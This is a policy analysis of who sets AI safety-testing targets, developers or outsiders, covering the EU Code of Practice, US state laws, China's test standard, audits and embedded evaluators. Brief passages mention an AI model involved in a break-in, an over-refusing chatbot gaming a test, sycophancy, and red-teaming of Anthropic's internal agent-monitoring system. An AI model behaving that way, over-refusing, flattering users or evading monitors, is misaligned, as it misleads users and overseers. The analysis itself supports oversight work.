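Outside pressure probably hastened OpenAI's release test for emotional reliance, but OpenAI still decided what the test would measure and what score was good enough. Target-setting means deciding which risks a developer must measure and what result is acceptable. It is internal if the developer decides and external if a regulator or other outsider does. Until 2025, American developers set almost all of their targets themselves. Since then, the European Union and several American states have begun to set some of them.

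### The case for developers

A developer's staff can notice a problem while a model is still in training, change the training and test again the next day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. The Forum's members benefit from this view, but an outsider who first gets access to a model two weeks before launch probably could not do the same job.

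Developers can also revise their tests quickly. OpenAI had a sycophancy test within about three months of its failure in April 2025. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took nine months. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended reviewing the chapter perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

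Numbers in a law can go out of date too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The drafters wrote their chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years.

When each developer chooses its own targets, a bad choice affects only that company's testing. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and Google DeepMind started. If a regulator had imposed OpenAI's decision on everyone, Google DeepMind would have had less reason to build its manipulation tests, and OpenAI would have had no competitor to learn from.

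### The case for outsiders

A regulator has no product to release, so it loses no sales if a study takes six weeks. It can also require every developer to run a slow study, so that none gets ahead by skipping it. A company that sets a stricter target for itself can't stop its competitors from skipping the study.

Outsiders can speak for people the developer never meets. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) accept that most technical expertise is in private firms, but point out that workers and the public also have information needed to understand how AI affects different groups. A content moderator knows how the work affects her sleep, and a teacher may notice that pupils have stopped drafting their own essays.

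Some of the decisions are choices between public values rather than technical questions. For example, a computer scientist has no special authority to decide how many honest customers a bank's fraud detector may block. Mulligan and Bamberger want democratic processes to settle such conflicts.

External targets could also make results comparable across developers. OpenAI grades replies about emotional reliance against its own policy, so a competitor with a laxer policy could get a higher score with a worse model. A parent choosing between two chatbots would need results from the same test, graded by the same rules.

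### What the rules make developers measure

Most of the new rules are about catastrophes, but some cover everyday harms. The table compares the EU's Code, three American state laws on frontier models, two state laws on companion chatbots, and China's security standard for generative AI.

| Rule | Harms it brings in | Harms it mostly leaves out | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and other systemic risks the developer identifies | Harms that less advanced models cause just as easily | Voluntary; the legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
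| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes involving weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes or loss of control | Harms spread over many separate incidents | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same, with an annual audit | Much the same | From January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| California's and New York's companion chatbot laws | Suicidal thoughts, and users forgetting that they are talking to a machine | Gradual dependence and loss of skill | California since January 2026, New York since November 2025 |
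| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Banned political content, discrimination, commercial violations, and infringement of other people's rights | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control, for which it sets no quota | Since November 2025, as a recommended standard |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has the widest list. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they have to draw on include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy and the environment, so the list could include nearly everything that Reuel and colleagues found developers neglecting.

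A developer can then take most of these off the list. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale. A company could argue that stereotyping and emotional dependence fail the first condition, because small, old models stereotype people too, and people grew attached to much simpler chatbots. Speed and irreversibility also count towards calling a risk systemic, though the Code, unlike OpenAI's main framework, doesn't require harm to be sudden or permanent.

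Samwald and colleagues say more about how well developers must test. They consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, much longer than the few days some outside testers were getting in July 2026. Testers should also have a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. Independent evaluators must examine each systemic risk unless the model is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, or an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds no one qualified.

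Under the Code, outsiders partly decide which harms a developer tests. The developer still sets its own risk tiers and its own criteria for an acceptable result, but it has to justify both to the EU's AI Office.

The three American laws on frontier models cover fewer harms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and as a de facto national standard. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. The Illinois bill, in the text the General Assembly published before the governor signed it, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". That definition would probably not cover a thousand separate suicides to which a chatbot had contributed.

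Some of these omissions were deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was written by a group of academics at the request of California's governor. It says it does not cover AI's effects on labour or the environmental impact of data centres, and describes these as subjects for further work. Developers' release reports also say little about them, so a law built on the same priorities won't fill those gaps.

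The companion chatbot laws come much closer to addressing the harms that OpenAI's emotional reliance test covers. Both states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at intervals that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, California will also collect annual reports that include how many times an operator referred users to crisis services. That figure is a proxy metric, and it could rise because more users are in distress or because chatbots have become better at detecting it. Neither law requires operators to check whether their users have stopped seeing friends.

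China's standard is the only one of these rules with numerical quotas. It lists 31 risks, and a provider must write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. The provider then draws a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of another set it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

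A model can pass the test and still have serious faults. If the questions were spread evenly over the 31 risks, a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about three of them, such as discrimination by age, sex and health. It would fail only 9.7% of the test, so it would pass if it made almost no other mistakes.

### Checking a test and choosing a target

An outsider can check whether a developer ran its tests properly, test the same danger with different methods of their own, or decide which dangers matter. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first confirmation and the second robustness. To confirm a result, an assessor might rerun the developer's questions about laboratory work to see if the score is the same, or examine whether those questions measure skill at making weapons or just knowledge of microbiology. The Forum's account of third-party assessment includes no role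 for outsiders in choosing which harms to test.

Illinois will mainly require outsiders to check whether developers follow their own protocols. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Akerman, writing before the governor signed the bill, compared it to securities law. The state makes companies publish their protocols and be audited against them, but it doesn't judge whether a model is good or bad.

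Auditing a developer against its own promises can give it a reason to promise less, unless the law also says what the promises must include. Suppose a developer's framework covers three catastrophic risks and promises four tests for each. The developer passes its audit because it ran all twelve tests and reported them honestly. The audit doesn't cover emotional dependence, because the framework doesn't mention it. The next year, the developer removes one of the tests from the framework because it is slow and expensive, and passes again with less work.

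*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a broader role for auditors. They would define their own metrics and criteria, and compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and what the paper calls emergent social phenomena, which include addiction to AI and help with self-harm. Under this proposal, a developer couldn't avoid questions about dependence by leaving the subject out of its framework.

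Auditors probably shouldn't decide which harms they look at, since they could create work for themselves. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives this job to lawmakers, who would set criteria such as how severe and reversible a harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Evaluators would apply these criteria.

The table below shows who makes each decision at present. The entries simplify arrangements that are still changing.

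| Arrangement | Who chooses the harms | Who chooses the tests | Who sets the acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Illinois audit | Lawmakers | Developer | Developer |
| EU Code | Drafters for four risks, developer for others | Developer and outside evaluators | Developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Mostly the evaluator | Developer |
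| Government institute | Institute | Institute | Developer |
| China's standard | Standard's authors | Developer, within the listed categories | Standard's authors |

Outsiders have gained more say over which risks are tested than over what score a model must reach. Of these arrangements, only China's standard lets an outsider set that score.

### Arrangements between the two poles

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test: a government can do it alone, work with a contractor, or fund a third party through a grant, or the AI company can do it. The paper proposes choosing the developer of each test by capability and suitability, taking conflicts of interest into account. That seems more sensible than giving all tests to one side, because a company may be the only developer able to build one test but the least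 suitable for another.

Government institutes are well suited to testing for dangers that involve secrets, such as nuclear weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors may be particularly useful in classified areas. An institute can also study a harm that a company has dropped. The UK's AI Security Institute helped run the large persuasion experiments described earlier after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. But the institute needs developers' cooperation to see unreleased models, and it can't make a company act on its results because it has no regulation to enforce.

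Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production work similarly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR ran the first pilot at an AI developer in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

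In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not unwelcome findings. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body.

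Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models are aligned (behave as their developers intend). These are sensible priorities after the summer's break-ins, but an evaluator who covered all of them perfectly might learn nothing about whether lonely users become dependent on the models. They do want later assessments to look for "unknown unknowns", and an evaluator with an employee's access to conversation logs could find out things about dependence that no outside academic can.

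An independent verification organisation is an expert body, licensed by the state, that judges whether an AI system meets certain requirements. In September 2026, California created a way for these organisations to earn official recognition, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut passed a pilot scheme in May that allows up to five of them to assess systems against standards set by the state. Companies have a reason to volunteer, because passing gives them evidence they can use in civil lawsuits. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, but only for catastrophic risks.

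*Key Institutional Considerations* criticises this concentration on frontier models and catastrophes. The same model might screen job applicants in one company and draft emails in another, and only the first use may need an independent evaluation. Several of its authors work for evaluation organisations and would gain from a wider market for evaluations. Even so, a test of the model alone can't show whether a particular employer's system rejects older applicants.

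The paper compares the present system of paying evaluators with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The paper's alternative is a pooled fund, which the law would require companies to pay into. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator, so a company couldn't choose a lenient one. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, but the regulator still decides whether to approve them.

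Part of the pool would fund replication, retesting and work on incidents, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Another part would fund new methods, which could help with harms that lack a good measure. No developer wants to pay for a method that its competitors can use for free. If ten developers each paid £100,000, the money would cover participants' time in about 20 studies the size of the persuasion experiments, but not staff or other costs.

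### Whether external targets widen coverage

The best evidence on what happens when an outsider sets targets comes from English hospitals. From 2001, the government gave health service organisations annual ratings of zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets, and managers with poor ratings could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results.

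The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the second quarter of 2004. But Bevan and Hood also found gaming. Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside the hospital because the four-hour clock didn't start until they went inside. Some ambulance services recorded a suspicious number of responses at just under eight minutes, the target for life-threatening calls.

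The worst case was at Bristol Eye Hospital, which met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Follow-ups had no target, and the multitask model predicts that such work will be neglected. According to evidence given to Parliament, 25 patients lost vision over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

Bevan and Hood's findings suggest that an external target will get developers to work on the harms it names, but may draw effort away from others. The second effect should be weaker in AI, because developers can't take effort away from harms they have never worked on. But it is still a danger for voluntary work. If OpenAI needs more staff to satisfy auditors of catastrophic risk, for example, it may take them from its tests for emotional reliance, which no law requires.

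In AI, an external rule apparently widened one developer's official list of risks. The EU's Code named harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in July 2025, three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's governance framework, published the next year, included manipulation again, and its four risks match the Code's four, which is hard to explain without the Code.

The Code had less effect on testing, since OpenAI listed manipulation before it had worked out how to assess it. Google DeepMind already had tests when it added manipulation to its framework, two months after the Code appeared. But its researchers had called for such studies in 2024, so the Code may not have contributed much to those tests.

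The American state laws have probably widened coverage less, because the large developers already tested for most of the catastrophes the laws cover. The laws may still matter for developers that published no safety tests, and they make it harder for any company to stop testing.

In China, every provider that follows the standard must test its model with questions about discrimination, whereas two thirds of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues studied included no evaluation of bias. The two aren't directly comparable, because developers may run tests they don't publish. The standard also calls for a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords. Ren and colleagues' interviews showed how testing from such a list can become a narrow routine, though they don't establish that the standard caused this.

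Bevan and Hood suggested making measurement less predictable so that managers can't prepare for it. An AI regulator could do this by keeping test questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in a computer simulation with six invented developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups. It compared each benchmark score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matched. Hiding part of the test narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which skills the hidden part rewarded.

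The simulation can't predict what real companies would do, and Dave and colleagues offer it only as a source of hypotheses. It suggests that keeping a test secret won't fix it if it measures the wrong thing.

### Capture, checklists and missing information

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In AI it might start with staffing, because there are few qualified evaluators and many of them work for developers. *Key Institutional Considerations* warns of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter. The paper also cites a draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress, which would let the government act only against an imminent catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

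Those figures are nearly the same as those in the state laws. This might mean that developers shaped the definition, but California had already adopted similar numbers in 2025, so Anthropic may have copied existing law. Regulatory capture is hard to prove from a document, because a captured regulator and an honest one who agrees with the industry would write the same thing.

Target-setting by outsiders can have some safeguards that internal target-setting lacks. A law can bar evaluators from owning shares in a company they assess or selling it advice, as American law already restricts financial auditors. Publishing the list of targets also lets critics object before it takes effect. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its targets, commentators could object only after the decision. These safeguards won't help much if everyone qualified to object comes from the same few organisations, which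 is a good reason to include groups such as doctors, teachers and disability organisations when setting the targets.

A rule can also reduce testing to a checklist. Mulligan and Bamberger warn that when private firms manage public goals, the result can be "symbolic or ceremonial structures" that make a company look legitimate without protecting anyone. A developer could run an old bias benchmark every year and file the score without ever checking whether customers had complained.

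Samwald and colleagues try to avoid this by setting standards for the quality of tests. An evaluation has to measure what it claims to measure, hold up outside the laboratory and give the same result when repeated. These requirements will be harder to satisfy with a token effort than a fixed list of benchmarks, but also harder to enforce. An official can easily see that a test is missing but needs experts to show that one is invalid. The Code's drafters said in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. A short list of required tests together with a general duty to test well would probably work better than either alone.

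The third objection is that outsiders know too little. Developers know how they built and trained a model, and the businesses that use it know what happens to their customers, but often nobody collects that information. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, depended on a contractor for data about its automated system. When the state auditor asked for that data, the agency couldn't supply it completely or on time.

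The law can require companies to hand over what evaluators need. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that "insufficient evidence" be an official result. A developer that withheld its records would then have that finding published against it, and couldn't use the missing evidence to claim it had passed. This remedy only works for information that exists, so if a developer has never studied dependence, an evaluator with full access will find only the conversations themselves.

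Regulators can also learn from harms that appear after a release. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events, like those doctors use for drug side effects. The reports couldn't prove that a chatbot had caused someone's isolation, but a cluster of similar reports about one product would be a reason to require a proper study. Regulators could then add reported harms to the list without waiting for a developer to notice the problem or a family to sue.
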